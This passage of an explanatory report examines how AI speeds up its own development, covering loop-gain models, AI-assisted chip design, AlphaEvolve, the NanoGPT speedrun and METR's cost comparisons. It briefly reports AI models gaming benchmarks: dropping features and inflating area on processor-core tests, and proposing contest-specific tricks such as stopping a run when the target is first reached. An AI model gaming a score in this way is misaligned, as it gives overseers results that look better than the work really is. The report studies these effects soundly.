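Most of the change arrives within two years, but this timing depends on the assumed λ and φ. Setting both to 0.5 leaves r at 1 and the eventual pace unchanged, but makes every date in the table come twice as late. The timing also depends on how fast the inputs grow. In a field like semiconductors, with research effort growing by only 6.8 per cent a year and λ = 1, a new loop gain of 0.5 would take about 16 years to bring growth halfway to its new rate. A chip-design loop could therefore be strong and still show little effect for a decade, even before counting the time to build a factory.

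Growth speeds up in every column during the first two years. In the G = 0.8 case, the pace of progress nearly triples in the first year, and someone who watched only that year might reasonably conclude that it was running away. They might conclude the same if G rose gradually from 0.3 to 0.6 over several years, since the multiplier would keep rising until G stopped rising. A period of acceleration is therefore weak evidence that the loop gain has passed 1. Better evidence would be acceleration that continued after growth in the supply of people and chips had stopped speeding up and AI's share of the research had stopped rising.

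In the same simulation, a loop gain of 1.2 sends growth to infinity after about 11 months, partly because each simulated improvement takes effect immediately. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time taken by each loop rapidly approaches zero. He also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. So a loop gain above 1 need not send growth to infinity, although it could still accelerate growth drastically.

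In the simulation, if the supply of people and chips is frozen after growth has settled at G = 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about two-thirds in the first year and by nine-tenths within five. Growth fades quickly because researchers have been using up ideas so rapidly. After five years, efficiency is still rising by more than 40 per cent a year, which would count as rapid progress in most industries.

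*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds a similar threshold using a different model, with a six-month delay in the loop and a fixed limit to what current methods can achieve. In that model, too, more researchers or chips can speed up progress without bringing the loop closer to the threshold. One simulation holds outside research productivity constant and keeps the feedback below the threshold throughout. Without feedback, getting 50 per cent of the way to the limit takes 24 years, and getting 80 per cent of the way takes 96. Weak feedback cuts these times to about 21 and 74 years. The parameters are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, but the simulation shows how a loop that cannot sustain itself can save far more time on a distant goal than on a near one.

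### Growth spurts

The loop gain can rise above 1 during a growth spurt and then fall back, either because AI improves only part of the training process or because that part has limited room for improvement.

For two processes whose computing costs add up, Cunningham and colleagues calculate overall efficiency A from the separate efficiencies A1 and A2:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose AI can improve only the second process. The elasticity of overall efficiency (A) to the efficiency of that process (A2) equals the process's share of total cost. If each process accounts for half the cost, a 1 per cent improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. As the second process gets cheaper, its share of the cost shrinks, and so does the effect of improving it further.

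The loop gain shrinks in proportion to the second process's share of the cost, which can end a runaway early. If the gain starts at 2 when that share is half, it falls to the threshold of 1 when the share is a quarter. By then the second process is three times as efficient as at the start, but overall efficiency has risen by only 50 per cent. Overall efficiency stopped accelerating even earlier, because later gains in the second process added less and less to it. The spurt stalls unless AI also begins to improve the first process.

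A low ceiling on performance reduces the return to research. A kernel that starts at half its maximum possible speed can only double, and extra effort yields almost nothing as it nears the limit. If the kernel accounts for half of a training run's cost, doubling its speed raises overall efficiency by a third. Even if it accounts for the whole cost, the doubling is worth only about three months of progress at the no-feedback pace of 3.8 doublings a year. Low ceilings on individual programs do not imply a low ceiling on AI as a whole, because some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

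A spurt can still bring forward milestones that come long after it ends. In one simulation in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the feedback rises slightly above the threshold and falls below it again well before the nearer milestone. That milestone arrives after 13 years instead of 24, and the farther one after 25 instead of 96. A new architecture or training method could then raise the limit and start another spurt. If such discoveries came often enough, a series of spurts could look like fast, steady growth over a long period, even though the loop gain was above 1 for part of the time.

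Where growth spurts occur will probably depend on how many resources developers need to check a result. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work such as making a finished model run faster, where a test takes few resources, and less with designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes far more.

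## How much does AI help to design chips?

Checking a chip design takes more time and money as the work proceeds. A simulator can test a change to a small circuit within minutes, but a mistake that reaches the factory can cause months of delay and cost millions of dollars. *Loop Patterns Across the Stack* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard book on AI in computer architecture, argues that AI can work with little supervision where a bad result is easy to detect and reverse, but needs human sign-off where it is not. Chip designers have had most success with AI on problems with quick, reliable tests. Many of the gains they report are around 10 per cent and apply to a single part of a chip.

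### The stages of chip design

Chip design begins with the architecture. A small group of senior engineers decides how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip needs, and how data will move between them. They then test the plan for some months in simulators that run sample workloads.

Other engineers then write the hardware code, usually in a language such as SystemVerilog. This register-transfer-level (RTL) code specifies what each circuit does in each clock cycle. Verification engineers work alongside these engineers, looking for errors by simulating the code and, for some blocks, by mathematical proof. On a large chip, verification commonly takes more than half of the engineering effort.

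In physical design, a synthesis tool turns the code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Engineers use further tools to place every component, route the wires and check that signals arrive on time. One run of this software can take three days, and a team may repeat them for months. After a last round of checks, called sign-off, the company sends the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. Manufacture, packaging and testing take several more months.

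In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says it usually takes roughly 18 months to two years to get from the first hardware code to tape-out. The stages overlap so much that this time doesn't divide neatly between them.

AI tools are now used at every stage of chip design before manufacture, but engineers were already using electronic design automation (EDA) software rather than working by hand. This software, which companies such as Synopsys and Cadence sell, synthesises, places and routes circuits. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov says that "EDA has always been a type of AI", because it automated what people did. A fair test of a new AI tool therefore compares it with the best existing software as well as with human engineers.

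### Google's floorplanner and its critics

In 2021, a team at Google published a paper in the journal *Nature* on an AI system, later named AlphaChip, that does floorplanning. Floorplanning means deciding where to place a chip's macros, which are large components such as memory arrays. One section of a chip can contain hundreds of macros and millions of small logic gates, and the positions of the macros affect the length of the wires and how fast signals arrive.

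AlphaChip divides the area into a grid, and a neural network places the macros on it one at a time. Another program arranges clusters of small gates around them. The system then calculates a "proxy cost" from estimated wire length, component density and routing congestion. It uses reinforcement learning to adjust the network so that layouts with a low proxy cost become more likely. The network is first trained on other chip blocks, a step called pre-training.

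The *Nature* paper claimed that in under six hours AlphaChip could produce floorplans that matched or beat human ones on all key measures. In an earlier version of the paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the human floorplans came from a production team that had refined them for several weeks with feedback from a commercial tool.

Google has put AlphaChip's layouts into products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that three generations of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), used 10, 15 and 25 of these layouts, and that AlphaChip's margin over human experts widened with each generation.

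The critics doubted that reinforcement learning deserved the credit. In a 2022 draft written inside Google, Markov and his co-authors argued that well-tuned simulated annealing did better. This much older method makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help, but also accepts some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) also favoured annealing after running their own comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

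Goldie and colleagues replied that the first version of this comparison had skipped pre-training, used 26 data-collecting processes instead of 512, stopped training too early and relied on designs for outdated manufacturing technology. They also reported that a Google committee had found the 2022 draft's claims unsupported by its experiments, and that *Nature* had investigated the criticisms and upheld the AlphaChip paper. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Kahng was senior author of a placement program that Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat.

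Cheng and colleagues have since repeated the work, answering most of these objections. They started from the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024, doubled the recommended length of training and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. They used 256 processes to collect data, which they expected to slow training but not worsen the result.

Across nine combinations of chip design and manufacturing technology, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, although AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six combinations with the larger designs. A commercial placer from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On one processor, AlphaChip used 21,507 CPU-hours, annealing used 896 and the Cadence placer used fewer than three, counting one graphics chip as ten CPUs. Versions of the Cadence placer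 going back to 2019 did about equally well on one design, which partly answers Goldie and colleagues' complaint about comparisons with commercial software released years after their own.

The outside evidence on public designs is against AlphaChip, but it cannot show how AlphaChip performed on TPUs, whose designs are secret. According to Google's researchers, AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties each, in a blind internal study in 2020, but the software licences forbid a public comparison. They also argue that Google would not risk a multibillion-dollar chip project to protect a research paper, which is plausible. Both accounts may be right, because a network trained on TPU blocks could do well on other TPU blocks and poorly elsewhere. Markov cautions more generally that an AI design tool that works in five cases may not work in the sixth.

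The dispute has been bitter, but its outcome matters little to the feedback loop. In the nine tests, designs with the Cadence floorplan used between 8 per cent less and 2 per cent more total power than those with AlphaChip's, so even a clearly better floorplanning method would improve a chip by only a few per cent.

The tests also revealed a problem with proxy cost, the measure AlphaChip is trained to improve. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 of its layouts of one processor by proxy cost and compared that ranking with rankings by final measurements. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the score was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing violation, so a layout that looked better during training was hardly more likely to meet its timing targets. *DiversePlace* (2026) explains that the real measurements take too much computation to make during training,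 so learned placers commonly use a quick estimate of wire length. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by learning the goal from human experts' layouts.

### Learned circuits and commercial optimisers

Nvidia applied reinforcement learning to a smaller problem with a better test. An adder, the circuit that adds two numbers, must carry digits from one column to the next, and engineers can arrange the carrying logic in an enormous number of ways. Nvidia's system, PrefixRL, changed the arrangement step by step and used synthesis software to measure the resulting circuits' size and speed. In 2022, the company reported a 64-bit adder 25 per cent smaller than one from a leading commercial tool, at the same speed. It also said that its Hopper graphics chip contained nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. These are Nvidia's own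 figures, and they don't measure how much the circuits improved the whole chip.

Synopsys sells a broader optimiser, DSO.ai, which searches for good combinations of design-tool settings. Customers have used it on more than 100 chips that reached production tape-out. Synopsys claims more than threefold gains in productivity and power reductions of up to 25 per cent for customers including STMicroelectronics and SK hynix. The 25 per cent figure is the best result from many projects, so readers can infer little from it about the typical reduction.

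AI has also begun to contribute to architecture. Berkeley researchers built ArchAgent on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has simplified a TPU circuit. ArchAgent designs rules for what a processor should keep in its cache, a small, fast memory. In two days it found a rule that beat the previous best by 5.3 per cent in instructions per clock cycle on recordings of Google workloads. On an older benchmark that researchers had already worked on extensively, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent. Sagar Karandikar, one of ArchAgent's developers, told Tom's Hardware that people still supplied the high-level ideas while the language model worked out the details.

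### Language models that rewrite hardware code

Language models can edit the hardware code directly. A model proposes a new version of a circuit, and EDA software measures its power, speed and size and checks whether it behaves like the old one. If a check fails, the model can use the error report to try again. Arithmetic circuits suit this method well because software can compare the old and new versions exactly.

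OpenAI began using its o3-mini model this way in early 2025, while designing its first chip, Jalapeño. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* describes a redesigned multiplier that takes up about 15 per cent less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of logic gates by about 13 per cent in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10 per cent in the matrix unit. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports OpenAI's earlier figures, from August, as 8 per cent for the vector unit and the same 10 per cent for the matrix unit.

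Tests on the finished chip show that the smaller circuits work, but not how small they would have been without AI. OpenAI's hardware team was new and had no earlier code to build on, so its first drafts may have been easy to shrink.

The chip company AMD's designs are a harder test, because its engineers had already optimised them heavily. OpenAI claims improvements of "up to 14%" in power, performance and area on AMD's flagship graphics design, which is the gain reported in the press. OpenAI describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip design it has sent for manufacture. According to OpenAI, AMD also verified single-digit gains in important blocks of its next flagship processor. AMD's willingness to manufacture the new circuits is better evidence than OpenAI's own measurements, but AMD is a partner in the work and no outsider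 has checked the percentages.

Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that the gains apply to individual blocks and do not make the whole graphics chip 14 per cent faster. A single percentage for power, performance and area also does not show which of the three improved.

OpenAI's tests on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, show how hard it is to specify a good design. The company asked successive models to make each core execute more instructions per second. Every design had to pass correctness checks in simulation, and OpenAI hid the final workloads from the models. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both cores.

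Each of the five models did better at building a core from written requirements than at speeding up existing code. OpenAI gives one possible explanation, which is that the written requirements let the models leave out features of the original cores, such as performance counters and some instructions, that did little for the score. A design could also take up to 16 times the original area without failing. A commercial customer would reject many such designs, and OpenAI suggests that stricter limits on features, area and timing would make the test more realistic. Markov compares closing such gaps to "whack-a-mole", because a model asked for the "best" chip will exploit whatever the definition of "best" omits.

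Vendors are now building language models into their standard tools. In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys' software and return verified designs for engineers to review. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) lists design and verification products that Cadence and Siemens announced in February. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) covers research systems including VerilogCoder, which writes hardware code, and Saarthi, which attempts formal verification. Verification is the most valuable task to automate because it takes so much labour, but errors there also do the most harm, because a checker that misses a bug gives engineers false confidence in the design.

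Several start-ups want to automate the whole process. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded one of them, Ricursive Intelligence, to use AI to design better chips and then train better AI on them. Such chips will provide evidence of how strong this feedback loop is once they reach customers and someone measures them.

### What a 10 per cent gain is worth

If AI makes each new chip 10 per cent better than it would otherwise be, the value of that depends on how much chips improve between generations anyway. Shan and colleagues say Nvidia's Vera Rubin system delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200, a system from the previous generation, when both were at a similar early stage of software development. An extra 10 per cent would raise that to 5.9 times.

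These gains multiply, so doublings are the fair way to compare them. A 5.4-fold gain is 2.4 doublings, and a 10 per cent gain is 0.14 of a doubling. The table shows the same comparison for smaller generational gains, assuming two years between generations.

| Usual gain between generations | Extra growth from a further 10 per cent | Equivalent time at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14 per cent | 3.3 months |
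| 3-fold | 9 per cent | 2.1 months |
| 5.4-fold | 6 per cent | 1.4 months |

The middle column assumes that AI finds a new 10 per cent gain every time. If it shrinks a circuit once and later chips reuse the smaller version, those chips all benefit, but growth returns to its old rate. Even five new gains multiply to only 1.6, compared with 32 for five ordinary doublings. An adder can't keep shrinking by 15 per cent forever, so improvements to arithmetic circuits, like those to kernels, are more likely to produce growth spurts than lasting acceleration.

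A 10 per cent gain in one block also improves the whole chip by less than 10 per cent. If matrix units covered 30 per cent of a chip and vector units 10 per cent, savings as large as OpenAI's would free about 4 per cent of the total area. Designers could fill that space with more arithmetic units, but these would help little when the chip is waiting for data from memory. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) notes that memory speed is the main constraint when a language model generates its answer word by word.

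The same announcement reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was tested against. Most of that advantage cannot come from smaller arithmetic circuits. Jalapeño has newer memory than those systems, and its designers built the whole chip around running language models. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, so there is better evidence for the chip's speed than for AI's contribution to it. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) mentions that the chip is not designed for training new models, which further limits the feedback loop. Jalapeño could run AI researchers more cheaply, but OpenAI still needs other companies' chips to train their successors.

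### Shorter design cycles

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from design to production in nine months, but that period covers only the time from the first hardware code to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out in November 2025, and they expect production to increase gradually during 2027. Nine months is still at most half of Ho's lower figure for the usual time.

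Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so AI's share of the saving is unknown. Shan and colleagues think AI sped up the work, but they also credit heavy spending, practical design choices and an unusually good team. Ho told Tom's Hardware that his engineers avoided difficult technologies such as stacking chips in three dimensions. A revised version of Jalapeño delivers about 25 per cent more performance per watt than the first, which may mean the fast schedule left some mistakes to correct.

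OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more specific example of time saved. In Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*, he says that human experts agreed with the area savings the models had found, but would have needed about another month to find them. On this account, the engineers could have found the same savings themselves, but the models found them early enough to fit the schedule, which made the chip better.

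Faster design could matter more than smaller circuits. Suppose chips double in performance every two years and AI cuts nine months from each design project. If new factories and memory still arrive at their old pace, each chip can use technology that is nine months newer. Chips would then be about 30 per cent better at any given date, but would improve no faster from year to year. If design were the only thing delaying each generation, a new one could arrive every 15 months instead of every 24, and performance would grow 60 per cent faster.

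Ho expects something closer to the first case. He says OpenAI can design chips quickly but won't do so back to back, because the underlying technology won't be ready. He also doesn't want to "tape out something that is 2% better", since replacing a fleet of chips would cost more than the improvement is worth.

### Fewer engineers, or more designs

AI could also let a company design the same chip with fewer people. Ho says OpenAI did not replace its engineers, who "just became super productive", though he also thinks a smaller team can now do more. Markov has seen teams produce more rather than shrink. One of his examples is the network of metal that carries power across a chip. Engineers used to spend a couple of days turning a written description of it into a formal one that software can use. With AI, this takes a couple of hours, though someone must still check the result.

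The pace of progress depends on how much research the industry gets from its staff. Bloom and colleagues found that semiconductor research effort had to grow by about 6.8 per cent a year to keep Moore's law going. If AI tripled the productivity of every engineer, as Synopsys claims for some users of DSO.ai, it would offset about 16 years of that growth. If it tripled productivity in only a fifth of the work, output per engineer would rise by about 15 per cent, offsetting about two years of growth.

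Borivoje Nikolić, a professor of electrical engineering at Berkeley, expects engineers to use the time they save to explore designs they would not otherwise have tried, including new AI chips. Companies that use the time this way would report no staff cuts, but they would strengthen the feedback loop more than companies that cut their teams and kept making the same chips.

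## How much does AI help to improve training and inference software?

In the best-documented case of AI improving training software, a Google system cut the training time of the model it runs on by 1 per cent. Tests on small training runs have produced much larger speed-ups, up to 52-fold, mainly because the starting code left far more to improve.

### What there is to improve

Kernels are the easiest programs to test. An engineer can time a new one within seconds and check that it gives the same answers as the old one. Job scheduling, the assignment of tasks to machines, is also fairly easy to test, because a developer can try a new rule on records of past workloads and see whether it would have left fewer machines idle.

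Optimisers and architectures take much longer to test. An optimiser is the rule that sets how far each training step adjusts the numbers in a model, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns text into a prediction. A change to either may speed up a small model without helping a large one. METR (2026) notes that developers may not know how a new method affects a frontier model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. Training data is similarly hard to test, because the surest way to tell whether a new selection of text is better is to train a model on it.

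Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. They can change how they reward it for completing tasks, rewrite its harness, or make it cheaper to run. They can test a new harness without any training by having the same model attempt the same tasks with the old harness and the new one.

### AlphaEvolve's method

AlphaEvolve improves programs by guided trial and error. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that an engineer first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

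1. Pick a program from a database of earlier attempts, with a few others as inspiration.
2. Show these programs and their scores to a language model and ask for a change.
3. Apply the change and run the test.
4. Add the new program and its score to the database.

The engineer eventually takes the best program, but the database also keeps other promising versions, so later attempts can build on ideas that have not yet produced the top score. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones. Engineers can order the tests from easy to hard so that bad programs fail before using much computing.

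AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of proposals and a test that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, so it can practically spend about 100 hours of computing on testing each one. Testing 2,000 proposals at that rate would take 200,000 hours, and a full-size training run takes far more than 100 hours. AlphaEvolve therefore cannot test its ideas directly on frontier training runs. It also cannot work on problems that need a person to carry out the experiment.

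### Why a 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent

Google first used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. According to Google Cloud, a new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, and that Google's designers checked the change before adding it to an upcoming chip.

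The result most directly relevant to the feedback loop is AlphaEvolve's improvement to a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel multiplies large tables of numbers by dividing the job into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made the kernel 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

The second figure is much smaller because the kernel takes up only a small part of the run. A calculation that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so if this shortened the whole run by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5 per cent. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has met it in its own organisation, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

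Gemini is also the model behind AlphaEvolve, so here AI did speed up the making of its own successor. But if effective compute doubles 3.8 times a year, the pace used earlier for growth without feedback, a 1 per cent saving equals about a day and a half of progress, and ten such savings equal about two weeks. They would justify the effort financially, since 1 per cent of a $100 million training run is $1 million, but they would hardly change the growth rate.

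Google DeepMind's one-year update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), says that programs found this way now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Digital Today reports a 20 per cent cut in the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage (write amplification). Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite another system, TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it works on a problem. Its version of a kernel used in AlphaFold beat the best human versions by more than 15 per cent. The kernel engineers who had set the problem said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

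### The NanoGPT speedrun

Other experiments have let AI change a whole training program, though only for small models. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters as quickly as possible. The rules fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), the training text and how well the model must predict unseen text. Contestants can change the architecture, the optimiser and most of the code.

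Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) sorted the records by how original their ideas were. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ideas produced the remaining 1.5-fold or so. When the records are sorted by where the techniques came from, those copied from elsewhere produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones 3-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold.

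Four of these records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Cunningham and Shetty put the gains from two of them at about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. METR rated none of the four as deep, though it says recent human records look similar. One agent, Station, found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the program ignore one of its settings. Nobody has published how much computing the agents used, how often they failed or how closely people directed them.

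The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave more of these details for his own experiment in March 2026. He let an agent edit the training program for a model of about the same size, with each trial limited to roughly five minutes on one H100. In about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent, or roughly half a per cent each. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the program himself. Cunningham and Shetty describe them as mostly adjustments to settings, and Karpathy did not consider them groundbreaking research.

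### What $10,000 of AI research buys

In July 2026, METR compared the cost-effectiveness of AI agents and people. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. On a smaller budget, the agent would make more progress than the person.

METR first estimated the cost of progress when people do the work. Two leading speedrun contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind each record, then raised the model's estimates to match the contributors' accounts. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent saved, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

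METR then had six AI models try to improve on record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. The speedrun's target and hardware stayed the same. Each agent had 32 H100s for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The reruns showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

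Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent. Contributors cut the training time by 57 per cent between January 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace a 1.5 per cent gain takes about eight days.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas, but only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips, and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". He rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the contest, such as stopping the run when the model first reached the target.

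These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent improvement cost people $1,000 to find, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The study is therefore better evidence that recent models outperform older ones than it is of an agent's dollar value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* also points out that METR did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and that it measured agents working alone, whereas most researchers work with AI.

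### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic gives every new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The starting program and the measure of success stay fixed. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

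A 52-fold gain is compatible with METR's 1.5 per cent because the two tests started from very different programs. Dozens of people had worked for two years on the code METR's agents started with, while Anthropic's starting code evidently had plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code could be improved and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". The rise from threefold to 52-fold is more informative because every model had the same task, and it shows that Claude became much better at this work within a year. The human figure is less useful as a limit, because a researcher with several weeks might get well past fourfold.

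### The apple-picking model

An agent that finds a week's worth of improvements in a day could presumably find two weeks' worth in two days. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this tends not to happen by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones. People can reach every apple but pick more slowly. If a share h of the apples is within the robot's reach, then:

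share of apples left = h × e^(−uX − vY) + (1 − h) × e^(−vY)

X is spending on agents, Y is spending on people, and u and v are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples. The second covers the high ones, where spending on agents has no effect. In the table's invented example, agents can reach 20 of the 100 apples and, for the same money, search for those 20 ten times as fast as people do.

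| Spending | Apples picked by an agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 8 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 13 | 10 |
| $4,000 | 17 | 18 |
| $8,000 | 20 | 33 |
| $16,000 | 20 | 55 |

The agent's expenditure horizon here is about $3,700, where the two columns cross. The best point to switch to people is much earlier, after about $1,600, because from then on they find more apples for each extra dollar. Dividing an $8,000 budget this way yields 35 apples, only two more than spending it all on people.

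With the multiplier derived earlier, feedback raises the growth rate for as long as the feedback lasts. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, each generation of agents produces one jump, and people then continue at their old percentage rate. A later generation reaches higher and produces another jump. Frequent jumps could add up to fast, steady growth, as the growth spurts described earlier could, but only while every generation reached new apples. Agents could sustain an acceleration by themselves only if the apples just above their reach were dense enough for each increase in reach to lead to a larger one. If agents reached a dense patch and then a sparse one, they would produce a growth spurt.

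METR's speedrun results fit part of this model. Newer agents found improvements that older ones could not, and the two best agents were better value than people at first but worse later. The human results also fit. In the model, people keep finding the same fraction of the remaining apples, and METR found that a 1 per cent gain took contributors about as much effort after they had doubled the training speed as before. In the Jones model, this would put φ at 1, though METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

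It is less clear that the agents hit a ceiling. METR describes their progress as L-shaped, with a quick gain followed by a plateau, but it also reports that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount from each doubling of their spending, well into the thousands of dollars. With returns like these, the gain per dollar shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, whereas in the apple-picking model another doubling eventually brings nothing. Runs of $10,000 are too short to show whether the agents' gains would eventually stop.

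A better test would start the same agents from several points in the speedrun's history. In the model, how well an agent compares with a person should depend on earlier work by agents but not on earlier work by humans. METR tried starting from record 12, but the AI models had learned about later records during training, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". Starting from record 78 has a different drawback, because agents had already contributed to it and may have made some of the easy improvements.

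### Improvements after pretraining

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to be better at improving harnesses than pretraining, because testing changes to a harness takes few resources. Early results support this. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, describes a research agent called AIDE² that edited its own program for eight days without help. It found seven successive improvements, including better ways to search for solutions and manage its memory. On tasks it had not practised, it matched or beat a hand-tuned research agent.

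Another system in the survey, ELITE, raised a coding agent's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 85.6 per cent without changing the underlying model. The gain was far larger than agents achieved on the speedrun, though a benchmark score cannot be compared directly with a saving in training time. Two other methods reached 86.7 and 88.3 per cent, so all three may have been close to the highest score a better harness could achieve on that test.

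Agents have also tried to invent new training methods. Anthropic asked a group of them how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

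### Cheap checks and room to improve

AI agents have contributed most where testing takes few resources, but the remaining gains there are often small. This table's estimates of how much improvement remains are rough, especially for methods used after pretraining.

| Kind of improvement | Cost of checking a change | Room left | Carried over to frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Low | Small where experts have already tuned them | Yes, with a 1 per cent saving for Gemini |
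| Job scheduling | Low | Limited by idle capacity | In use at Google, but the 0.7 per cent covers all its computing |
| Optimisers and architectures | Low for small models, up to millions of dollars at full size | Large | Muon has, but people invented it |
| Training data | High, because it takes a training run | Unclear | Not tested in the speedrun, which fixes the data |
| Methods after pretraining | Low for harnesses, higher for training methods | Probably large | Harness changes do not alter the training run, and Anthropic's new training method transferred poorly |

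Muon is an optimiser from the speedrun's third record, where it cut training time by 21 per cent. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. So a discovery made on a tiny model can help train frontier models. Many of the speedrun's smaller tricks probably would not, and the maintainer thought most of the agents' changes would help little with other models.

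Even though the training run took under two minutes, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most of METR's agent runs. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which kept 32 chips available to each agent throughout. One of the human contributors spent only about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, and another told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". People chose their experiments more carefully than the agents did, which matters far more when each experiment is expensive. An agent can try 700 changes at five minutes each, but no developer could test 700 architectures at full size. Agents could contribute much more to architectures and optimisers if they learned to predict from small runs which changes would still work in large ones.

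## How long does each improvement take to feed back?

A better training program or chip contributes to the feedback loop only once it has produced a better or cheaper model that is doing research. This takes much longer for chips than for software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses such delays to compare the feedback loops that run through software, chip technology and chip production.

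### Software, chip technology and chip production

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data or post-training methods. The developer uses them to train a new model, then uses that model to find further improvements. The main delay is the training run, which takes about three months for a frontier model. Fine-tuning, an extra round of training for a finished model, takes much less time.

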